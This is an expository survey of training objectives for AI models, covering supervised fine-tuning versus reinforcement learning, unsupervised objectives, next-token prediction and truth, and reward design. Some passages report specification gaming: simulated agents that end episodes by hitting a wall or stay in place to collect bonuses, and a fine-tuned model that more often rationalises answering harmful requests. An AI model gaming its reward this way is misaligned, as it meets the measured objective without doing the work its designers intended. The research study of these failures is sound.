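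SFT can also teach a model to state facts it hasn't learned. If a demonstration gives the population of a small town and the model hasn't learned that figure, training makes the figure more likely after that question. The habit of stating a number carries over to other questions. The demonstrator could write "I don't know" instead, but would need to know which facts the model lacks. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which student models copied a teacher model's style and confidence without its accuracy. A reward can score a wrong answer below an admission of ignorance without anyone needing to know what the model has learned.

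Teaching the missing facts first can weaken a model's other abilities. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, its score on questions about them rose from 18% to 43%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. With 30% chat data mixed in, the instruction-following score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as the teacher, then raised it to 83%, and the model scored 41% on the company questions.

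### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

The best-known comparison of the two methods is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which used two tasks. In GeneralPoints, a model combines the numbers on four cards into an expression that equals 24. In V-IRL, it follows directions through real streets. The researchers gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some initial SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. For the tests of new rules, both methods used the same amount of computation.

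They trained the model under one set of rules and tested it under another. In the card game, for example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. They also tested changes in appearance, such as using red cards after training on black ones. The table gives scores in per cent. For the new direction words, the score is the share of correct moves.

| Change between training and test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
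|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, streets given as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, streets given as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them all. In the card game, the size of the gains depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. The score under new card values rose by about 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

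The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% looks like the Sokoban result, and Lin and colleagues argue that unvarying prompts explain much of it. When they trained the Qwen model on varied prompts and demonstrations that included written reasoning, it succeeded at least 97% of the time on Sokoban with renamed moves, compared with 55% to 76% after reinforcement learning. It also did better on larger puzzles. One exception was a five-card version of GeneralPoints, on which a Llama model scored 23% after SFT and 37% after reinforcement learning.

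The length of training matters too. Ren and colleagues found the familiar weak generalisation after training a model for one pass through a set of long worked solutions in mathematics. After eight passes, the same model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. The larger model also rationalised answering harmful requests more often, doing so in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3% before training.

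Hou and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning gets more data than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in many comparisons. In their set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts per question, while SFT used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a Qwen model's average on general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT scored lower. SFT did about as well when it used the same total number of attempts, about 138,000, and did better with a mixture of two sources.

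These results suggest that the memorisation attributed to SFT comes more from narrow or scarce demonstrations than from the method itself. They don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because SFT was copying behaviour that reinforcement learning had found. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model already trained with reward on the same tasks, and 90% of the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' study came from the reward-trained model that SFT was compared with.

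Other papers also report a gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that reinforcement learning consistently outperformed SFT in legal translation, and cites a study in which it scored 8 points higher on unfamiliar medical questions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that the gap exists for models that process images, but proposes to close it by filtering the training data.

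### When to start with demonstrations and when to move on

A designer who has demonstrations does not have to write a reward. For example, folding a towel in front of a camera is easier than writing a formula that scores every possible arrangement of the cloth. Demonstrations also start the learner near acceptable behaviour, so it causes less damage while practising.

SFT usually comes before reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to learn from. Chu and colleagues tried to skip SFT, but every attempt failed because the untuned model produced rambling text in which the checking program could not find an answer to score. Lin and colleagues' models also earned almost no reward at first, but ten steps of SFT were enough to get them started. However, Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning could not restore performance under new rules after too much SFT. The survey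 *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that SFT helps later reinforcement learning mainly when the original model is weak, and can harm it when the model is strong.

Demonstrations may no longer be enough if the model closely matches held-out demonstrations but fails when it acts on its own, especially on longer tasks. The same is true if more recordings of the same kind stop helping, as happened with the kart. In both cases, the first thing to try is asking the expert or a teacher model what to do in the situations the learner reaches. This won't help if the expert doesn't know either, or if the learner already performs as well as the expert and the designer wants it to do better. Reviewers may also begin to prefer some of the model's own attempts to the demonstrations. Further copying would then pull the model back towards the worse answers,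 but the reviewers' preferences could serve as a reward.

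## Choosing a prediction task for unlabelled data

Most data come without labels. A hospital may hold millions of scans but have usable diagnoses for only a few thousand. Training on unlabelled data, known as unsupervised learning, still needs an objective. Because no labels define the right output, the objective reflects the designer's assumptions about which patterns matter.

Suppose a library wants a program to sort its books into groups without naming the groups in advance. The program could sensibly divide them by subject, reading age or language. If the designer measures the distance between two books by how many words they share, a French cookbook will end up closer to a French novel than to an English cookbook, so the designer has chosen to sort by language, perhaps without noticing.

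### Three requirements that no clustering method meets

A clustering method takes a set of items and the distance between each pair, and divides the items into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the distances are in miles or kilometres.
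- **Richness:** every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the groups stay the same if items within a group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.

To see why, suppose a method had all three properties and we used it to group some villages. By richness, there is a set of distances, D, for which every village forms its own group. If we multiply any other set of distances, E, by a large enough number, every distance becomes greater than the matching one in D. Changing D into the enlarged E only moves separate groups further apart, so by consistency every village is still on its own. By scale invariance, the original E gives the same result. Every set of distances therefore leaves every village on its own, which contradicts richness.

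Practical methods give up one of the properties. A method that keeps joining the nearest villages until three groups remain cannot return two or four groups, so it lacks richness. Joining all villages less than 5 kilometres apart violates scale invariance, because doubling every distance can break up a group. The designer could instead set the threshold at half the largest distance, but this violates consistency. If villages A and B are 6 kilometres apart and C is 10 kilometres from both, the threshold is 5 kilometres and all three are separate. If C moves to 20 kilometres from both, the threshold rises to 10 kilometres and A and B merge, even though they are still 6 kilometres apart.

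The theorem rules out a clustering method with no built-in preference about the number or scale of the groups, but clustering can still be useful. For example, a delivery company with three vans loses nothing by asking for three groups.

### Why data alone cannot separate the causes of variation

Designers also use unlabelled data to learn representations. A representation is a list of numbers that summarises an input, and other models can use it in the input's place. Researchers have long hoped to learn disentangled representations, in which each number tracks one cause of variation, such as the size or position of an object in a picture. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data alone.

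Suppose a program draws circles whose size, a, and brightness, b, vary independently, each following the same bell curve around zero. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The new quantities are also independent and follow the same bell curve, and a and b can be recovered from them. A second program could therefore choose u and v at random, convert them to a size and a brightness, and draw the same range of pictures. A representation that has separate numbers for size and brightness is disentangled with respect to the first program but not the second, because each number depends on both u and v. The pictures contain no evidence about which program drew them, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that even infinite data would not help.

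The theorem covers two or more independent causes, and distributions other than the bell curve. But it concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have a structure that a well-chosen network tends to learn, so Locatello and colleagues also tested what happens in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true causes were known. The models covered six methods, six strengths of each method's penalty for encouraging disentanglement, and 50 random seeds.

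On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No score that can be computed without labels reliably identified the good models. Settings that had worked on another, labelled data set matched or beat a random choice in only 59.3% of trials.

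All six methods were variants of one type of network, so the numbers may not hold for other types. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that more disentangled representations reduced the number of labels needed for later tasks. A designer who wants a representation for a particular task can therefore skip disentanglement and test candidate representations on a small labelled sample of that task.

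### What self-supervised tasks make a model keep

A task is self-supervised if its targets come from the data themselves, as when a model predicts the next word in a text. Training favours information that lowers the loss, so the choice of which part of the data the model must predict influences what information it retains.

Almost any information about a text helps predict the next token somewhere, including grammar, arithmetic, the plot of a novel and the author's spelling mistakes. The model therefore learns a lot of this information, whether or not developers want it. Every token serves as a target, and the trained model can write text one token at a time without further changes. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) gives this match with left-to-right writing as one reason next-token prediction remains dominant for language models.

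A masked task hides parts of the input and lets the model use what comes before and after each gap. In "The ___ barked at the postman", the best clue comes after the gap. Using both sides suits models that classify or search text, but writing from left to right takes extra work because the later words don't exist yet. Grammar and a few nearby words are often enough to fill in one missing word, while a missing paragraph requires some grasp of the argument. Similarly, a model can fill a small gap in a photograph by continuing the surrounding texture. If the loss compares pixels, a patch of grass counts as much as a patch of the same size on the animal standing on it.

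The third common task is to match two views of one item. The designer makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains a network to give them similar representations. A common loss is

−ln [e^s(a, a′) / (e^s(a, a′) + e^s(a, b₁) + … + e^s(a, bₙ))],

where s measures the similarity of two representations, a and a′ are the two copies, and b₁ to bₙ are other photographs. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking out the copy of a from a line-up. Without the other photographs, the network could make every pair perfectly similar by giving all photographs the same representation.

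A network trained to match two altered copies of the same image tends to discard whatever differs between them, because those differences don't help it match the copies. If the copies are recoloured, the network learns to ignore colour, which helps it recognise a car at dusk but not judge whether a tomato is ripe. But if the designer leaves the colours alone, the network may match the copies by their overall colouring and learn little about the objects. The right alterations therefore depend on the later task, even though the training data has no labels for it.

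### Fit to text and truth

The next-token loss has the same form as the loss for supervised fine-tuning. It adds up −ln q over the tokens of a text, where q is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. But the text can come from any source, and nobody needs to have chosen it as an example of good behaviour.

Suppose 100 texts contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 70 of them continue with "Sydney" and 30 with "Canberra". Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, the average loss on the next word is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3. A model that gave "Canberra", the true answer, a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 would have a loss of 3.23, and training would move it back towards the false answer. The best predictor answers "Sydney" seven times out of ten on average if it picks words in proportion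 to their probabilities, and every time if it always picks the most likely word. More text with the same mixture of claims would not change this.

The model's answer can depend on the wording of the prompt. Suppose 20 of the 100 texts are atlases that all have "Canberra", and 70 of the other 80 (87.5%) have "Sydney". A model that can recognise an atlas gets a lower loss by answering "Canberra" there and giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.875 elsewhere. It will then usually answer "Sydney" in casual conversation, even though it has learned the right answer.

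Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* that a model trained on accurate data can still make things up, because a likely continuation may be plausible without being grounded in reality. If a model has seen nothing about an obscure chemist's birthday, its best prediction is to spread the probability over the whole year, so any date it writes will almost certainly be wrong.

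The prediction loss doesn't measure how useful a model's output is. In a collection of exam papers, one question usually follows another, so a model that predicts this text well may respond to a question by writing the next one instead of answering it.

### Whether prediction supplies a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers large language models a dead end. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that next-token prediction is "not a substantive goal" because predicting tokens does not influence them. He thinks a goal must concern the world outside the system.

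Sutton's second argument is that a language model can't have prior knowledge. He describes a prior as an initial belief about some truth against which it can later be checked, and nothing in a language model's set-up defines the right thing to say in a conversation. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so prior beliefs about it can be tested. He adds that a language model predicts what a person would say rather than what will happen.

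Patel replies that imitating text gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and designers can then train it on the results of its own attempts. He points to language models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepts that a mathematics problem can supply a goal, but thinks knowledge of the physical world has to come from acting and observing the consequences.

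They disagree less about prediction than this suggests. In Sutton's account, an agent learns its model of the world from everything it senses, and reward is a small but crucial part of that. He objects to an agent predicting other people's words instead of the results of its own actions.

Sutton seems right that the next-token loss supplies no goal in his sense. It ranks predictions by how well they fit the text, not by what happens when someone acts on them. Prediction may still build knowledge, because a later reward can provide the missing check on consequences. Researchers can measure whether a model trained on prediction then learns better from reward.

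Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured how pretraining affects later training with reward in chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. After some supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise. For a given amount of reward training, a model's pretraining loss predicted its final performance on the puzzles. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster with reward. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

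But prediction had diminishing returns. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to devote to reward rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew.

Sutton's best counterexample is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. He says that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in the long run. Shen and colleagues consider learning from scratch impractical for language models at present, because an untrained model has an enormous number of possible outputs and almost never earns a reward. Their results support Patel's view of prediction as a starting point for today's methods, but whether learning from experience will eventually replace it, as Sutton forecasts, remains open.

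### Adding reward during pretraining

Some researchers now use reward during pretraining. In several of these methods, the reward still measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, but the model can reason before it predicts.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, rather than training one from scratch. They trained it on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, having it write out its reasoning before predicting the next token. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the text and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens, the new model's accuracy was 23.75%, compared with 20.43% for the original model predicting without writing out its reasoning. After both models received further reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, the new model scored 58.3%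 and the original 52.7%.

Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, and the model's score on the checkable questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. The drop may have more to do with the starting model, which had already been through reasoning training, than with next-token training, so the comparison may overstate their method's advantage. *LoopRPT* (2026) continued next-token training on text from the same collection with Ouro-1.4B, which had not been through the same reasoning training. Most scores barely changed, and the score on the MATH500 mathematics test rose from 20.6% to 29.4%. The large drop in that experiment came from a standard form of reward training, which reduced the score on school-level word problems from 78.2% to 4.2%.

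An exact-match reward gives no credit for a prediction that was nearly right. *RLP*, from NVIDIA, instead rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it helps:

reward = ln p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − ln p̄(next token | text so far).

Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions, which predicts without reasoning. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual next token from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is about −0.69. The average is updated slowly because a baseline that followed the model exactly would push the rewards towards zero, while a fixed one would become too easy to beat.

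The table gives average scores in per cent on mathematics and science tests, before and after the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Last stage of pretraining | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | None added | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | More next-token prediction | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
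| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion parameters | Next-token prediction | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron Nano, 12 billion parameters | RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

In a separate test with equal computation, the small model averaged 43.4% after RLP and 38.0% after next-token training on 35 times as much text, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. But later training cut RLP's lead on the larger model from 18.5 points to 2.8, and on one average of science scores the model without RLP finished ahead, at 66.9% to 64.8%. Later training would apparently have added much of what RLP added early.

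*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) applies reward to longer passages. The model predicts either the next segment of a text or a missing segment between two others, and the reward depends on how the prediction compares with the original. All these methods still score predictions against the text, so if most texts have "Sydney", a model gets more reward for reasoning that leads to "Sydney".

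Tan and colleagues, at Meta, changed the standard for judging predictions. Their method splits a document into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. The model writes several continuations, and a stronger, already trained model judges them for quality, safety or factual accuracy. The model then learns to prefer the best to the worst. In some versions, the candidates also include the original continuation or a rewritten one. This method lets the model practise continuing an unsafe text safely, which it could not do if the designers deleted all such texts.

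In a test on a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, using the method to train for factual accuracy raised the model's average score on factuality tests from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after more next-token prediction. Training for safety raised its average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1. But training for one did not improve the other, so a designer who wants both has to include both in the reward.

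The factuality gain is probably smaller than it looks. The model that judged the training also scored most of the factuality tests, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model scores text rather than greater accuracy. TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, includes multiple-choice questions that need no judge, and scores on these rose from 22.4 to 27.7 under one scoring method and from 35.9 to 42.5 under another. The judge was also instructed to assume that the original human continuation was accurate, although it could use its general knowledge as well, so a falsehood in the original text could pass as a reference answer.

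When Tan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, next-token training on safely rewritten text raised the safety score from 85.2 to 96.7, and adding the judge raised it only to 97.5. The judge made more difference to quality. On ordinary text, the judged model's continuations beat those of a fixed comparison model 32.4% of the time, while those of the model trained only on rewrites did so 1.6% of the time. In another test, they trained a model on its own continuations without a judge, and it ended up writing safe but meaningless strings of words and symbols.

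### When to use prediction and what to add

Prediction on unlabelled data is most useful early in training, when the designer doesn't yet know every task the model will have, or when labels are scarce but a later task needs a good representation. If the designer has enough labels for one narrow task, a simple supervised model may do as well with less computation.

The designer should choose the task based on what the model must retain. A text generator needs practice at continuing text, and a fruit-sorting system must not learn to ignore colour. Reserving a small labelled sample of the intended use and testing on it throughout training also helps. The prediction loss was a good guide in the chess experiments, where it closely tracked performance on puzzles, but no score computed without labels was a good guide in the disentanglement experiments. If the loss keeps falling while the score on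 the labelled sample stays flat, the model is learning patterns that the later task doesn't need.

A model trained to continue text can do so truthfully or falsely, and it may follow an exam question with a helpful answer or with another question. Demonstrations or a reward are needed to teach it which continuation people want, and they can do this provided that someone checks the facts against something other than how often a claim appears in the training text.

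## Stating a task as cumulative reward

To train an agent on reward, a designer has to decide what the agent can observe and do, when it gets a reward, when an episode ends and how much weight later rewards get. Each of these decisions can change which behaviour is best.

### Markov decision processes, return and value

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

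- a set of states, such as a robot's possible positions and battery levels
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function, R(s, a), which gives the reward for taking action a in state s.

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it.

A state is Markov if it contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A photograph of a rolling ball is not a Markov state because it doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Two common remedies are combining the last few observations and giving the policy a memory (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). The reward in a basic MDP is also Markov, so it can't depend on earlier history, and whether every goal fits this form is debatable.

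The return is the discounted sum of the rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return is the first reward, plus the second multiplied by the discount factor γ, plus the third multiplied by γ twice, and so on. If the rewards are 0, 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the return is 0.81.

The value of a state, V(s), is the average return over many attempts that start in that state and follow a given policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Its value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

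V*(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′)],

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. In words, the value of a state under the best policy is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of wherever that action leads.

Murphy illustrates the effect of the discount factor γ with a column of five cells, in which an agent moves up or down. The episode ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell, and only entering the bottom cell earns a reward, of 1. With γ = 0.9, the cell next to the bottom has a value of 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the cell above it 0.81, so the best action is always to move down. With γ = 0, only the move into the bottom cell has any value, so an agent further away has no reason to approach it. With γ = 1, moving up from the middle cell is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can turn round later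 and still receive the full reward.

### One policy-gradient update

Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly can solve a small MDP, but a language model has far too many possible states for this to work. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. The agent tries the task, the environment scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

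Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by the lift or the stairs. Its policy has one parameter, θ, and it takes the lift with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, p is 0.5. An update then has four steps:

1. **Try.** The robot makes four deliveries, two by each route.
2. **Score.** Both deliveries by lift arrive on time, but only one by the stairs does. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.
3. **Compare.** The average reward is 0.75. Subtracting it leaves 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75.
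4. **Adjust.** The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen route is 0.5 for the lift and −0.5 for the stairs. Multiplying each gradient by the matching number from step 3 and averaging gives (0.125 + 0.125 − 0.125 + 0.375)/4 = 0.125. With a step size of 1, θ rises to 0.125 and p to about 0.53.

Subtracting the average removes an effect of chance. Suppose all four deliveries had been on time and three had happened to use the stairs. Without the subtraction, the update would be (0.5 − 1.5)/4 = −0.25, and the robot would use the stairs more often just because it had tried them more. With the subtraction, the update would be zero. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines, describes reinforcement learning experiments that used the same correction. The model answered each mathematics problem several times, and the average reward for that problem was subtracted from the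 reward for each answer.

For longer tasks, the update estimates

average over attempts of (G − b) · [∇ ln π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ ln π(a_T | s_T)],

where b is the average return and ∇ ln π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. In words, raise the probability of every action in an attempt that did better than average, and lower it for every action in an attempt that did worse.

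Training the robot doesn't require a model of how lifts work. The probability of a whole attempt is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on θ, so they disappear from the gradient. The score given to an attempt doesn't depend on θ either, so the designer can use any program or person as the grader, even one that provides no gradient.

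*Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning and supervised learning* (Benhamou, 2019) shows that policy gradient methods can be written as supervised learning with discounted rewards in place of labels. In effect, the agent trains on its own attempts as if they were demonstrations, each with a positive or negative weight. But the attempts come from the current policy, so the agent has to collect new ones as the policy changes.

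### The discount factor as part of the goal

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 20 steps for a reward of 10. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 10γ²⁰ now. At γ = 0.9 this is 1.22, so the best policy waits. At γ = 0.8 it is 0.12, so the best policy takes the 1. The two options are equal when γ²⁰ = 0.1, or γ ≈ 0.89.

If the designer wanted the agent to take the 10 but set γ to 0.8, more training won't help, because taking the 1 already maximizes the agent's objective. Murphy therefore treats the discount factor as something the designer chooses, like the reward function.

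The effect of γ also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer doubles the number of decisions the agent makes per second, the same wait takes 40 steps, and at γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth only 0.15. To keep the original goal, the engineer has to raise γ to √0.9, or about 0.95.

One way to choose the discount factor γ is to treat 1 − γ as the probability that the task ends after each step. With γ = 0.95, the task then lasts about 20 steps on average. Murphy points out that this is only two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. That would be too short for a robot that is rewarded when it reaches the other side of a building.

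### Episodes, continuing tasks and ending conditions

An episodic task ends, so its return can be the plain sum of its rewards, with γ = 1. If a task could go on forever, the plain sum might be infinite, so the designer either discounts the rewards or maximises the average reward per step.

These forms can favour different behaviour. Suppose a warehouse robot can either start with a rush order worth 5 and then earn 1 per step, or spend the first step on maintenance and then earn 1.2 per step.

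| Objective | Rush order first | Maintenance first |
|---|---|---|
| Total over 10 steps | 14 | 10.8 |
| Total over 100 steps | 104 | 118.8 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 14 | 10.8 |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 104 | 118.8 |
| Long-run average per step | 1 | 1.2 |

Maintenance is better over 100 steps but not over 10. A discount factor of 0.9 gives the same totals as the 10-step episode, and 0.99 gives the same totals as the 100-step one. The rush order, like any other one-off gain or loss, has no effect on the long-run average, so a robot that did nothing for its first month could still have the best possible average.

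The condition for ending an episode is also part of the task, because the agent gets no rewards afterwards. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for reaching a door, and the episode also ends if it hits a wall. If the door is 30 steps away, reaching it gives a total of −20, while hitting a wall after two steps gives −2, so the best policy is to hit the wall. A bonus for every step without a fall can instead encourage the agent to prolong the episode. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a simulated movement task that stayed in place and collected the bonus for remaining upright.

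Time limits can cause subtler problems. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1, after which every step gives a reward of −1. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, the best policy is to jump at the last moment. An agent that can't tell how much time is left can't learn this, and its best policy is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forwards within a time limit. When the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to dive forwards at the end to gain a little more distance. This is the right behaviour for a race but not for a robot that has to keep going.

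If the real task has a time limit, the designer can include the remaining time in the state. If the limit exists only to make training convenient, the designer can instead add the estimated value of the last state to the return, as though the episode had continued. With the second method, a robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists the handling of ending conditions among the design choices that affect the final policy, and notes that researchers often overlook it or don't document it.

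### Credit assignment

A correct reward can still be hard to learn from if it doesn't show which actions were responsible for the result. Determining this is called the credit assignment problem. If a chess program opens well and then loses through one blunder, the basic policy-gradient update makes both the opening and the blunder less likely. The opening should do better than average over many games, but the program may have to play a great many before this becomes clear.

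A simple improvement is to score each action only by the rewards that follow it, since it can't have affected earlier ones. Another is to train a second network to estimate the value of each state. If the estimated chance of winning is 60% before a move and 20% after the opponent's reply, that move can get a score of about −0.4 before the game is over.

Using a value estimate makes the updates less noisy, but a poor estimate can penalize the wrong move. Complete returns don't have this bias but vary more from one attempt to the next, so practitioners often blend the two. Some developers now train language models without a value network. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these simpler methods became popular partly because they save memory.

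Learning from one result per episode is possible in simple cases. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) describes an agent that moved around a grid for 30 steps, with the goal in a different position each episode. It received a reward of 1 only if it spent the last three steps at or next to the goal. A basic policy-gradient method, averaging over 30 attempts per update, learned a good policy. Even a random policy can meet such a condition by luck, so the agent had successes to learn from.

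Punishing failure more heavily can either speed up learning or prevent it. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) studies a simplified mathematical model of reward learning. In one version, the learner receives a penalty unless every decision in an episode is correct. Larger penalties sped up learning at first, but above a certain size they made it fail altogether. This is probably because nearly all early episodes contain a mistake, so the penalty also discourages the correct decisions in them.

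### Exploration and sparse rewards

An agent can learn only about the actions it tries, which creates the exploration problem. If it always takes the action that looks best so far, it may never discover a better one, but each time it experiments, it risks earning less reward.

One common method, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated reward most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Another, Boltzmann exploration, takes an action more often the higher its estimated reward is. Murphy compares them on a choice between two actions. With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. Boltzmann exploration takes it 45% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second.

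Such methods may still not be enough if the reward is sparse, that is, zero for almost all states and actions. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options for each, and gives a reward only if all ten are correct. A random policy succeeds with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or on average once in 1,048,576 episodes. Until it succeeds, all its rewards are zero, so the policy-gradient update is also zero.

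If training on demonstrations raises the chance of each correct choice from 25% to 80%, the agent completes a task that needs ten correct choices in about one episode in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Designers can also start with easier tasks, add a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, or reward partial progress, although rewards for progress may change which policy is best.

Language models can stop exploring after they begin to succeed. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning but is unstable and prone to "diversity collapse", in which a model's answers become too alike. *bits per sample*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, suggests how this could favour shallow methods. A model is more likely to try a simple rule of thumb than a careful general approach, so the rule of thumb gets rewarded and becomes more common.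 The general approach may then become too rare for the model to try.

Exploration can also be dangerous. A car that makes ten decisions per second with ε = 0.01 would take a random action about every ten seconds. In a simulator this wastes only computing time, but on a road it could kill someone. Designers can train in simulation, start from demonstrations, restrict the available actions or have a person ready to intervene. Each of these has limits. For example, a simulator may not match the road, and a restriction that blocks dangerous actions may also block useful ones.

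### Information per episode

If an agent succeeds with probability p, a yes-or-no result carries an average of

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits per episode. In words, multiply the probability of each result by the number of bits that result would provide, then add the two products. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 0.5. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the two terms are about 0.0100 and 0.0014, so each episode carries only about 0.011 bits.

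A label carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right answer. At p = 0.001 this is about 10 bits, as much as the agent could get from nearly 900 episodes with a yes-or-no reward. Each episode can run to thousands of tokens, while the labelled answer might be a single token.

A low success rate also wastes most of a training batch. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average and answers a question 16 times, there is a 98.4% chance that all 16 answers fail. Subtracting the average reward then leaves every answer with a value of zero, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 50%, this almost never happens.

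Thinking Machines applied the limit of one bit per episode to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained with reward on 5.3 million episodes. By this count, the model received at most 5.3 million bits, fewer than the number of parameters in a small add-on for adapting a large model. In the company's experiments, training such an add-on with reward worked as well as training the whole model, which is consistent with reward providing little information.

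### Why use reward instead of labels

A reward carries few bits of information, but those bits are about whether the task succeeded. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that this is why reward can improve a language model within tens or hundreds of steps. It adds that training a model on its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though such training provides a signal at every token. The argument assumes that the reward measures what the designer wants.

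Reward can also score an action by its consequences. In chess, a reward for winning gives credit to a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate, even though a label based on what players usually do may count it as a mistake. Since the grader only has to recognise a win, the agent can find strategies that no person has demonstrated.

The best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. The move astonished expert commentators, and *bits per sample* cites it as a case of reinforcement learning teaching a model a new strategy. It also notes that AlphaGo had favourable conditions because it trained by playing against itself. Evenly matched opponents each win about half their games, so each result carries nearly a full bit of information. Even so, the training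 used a surprising amount of computation for its time.

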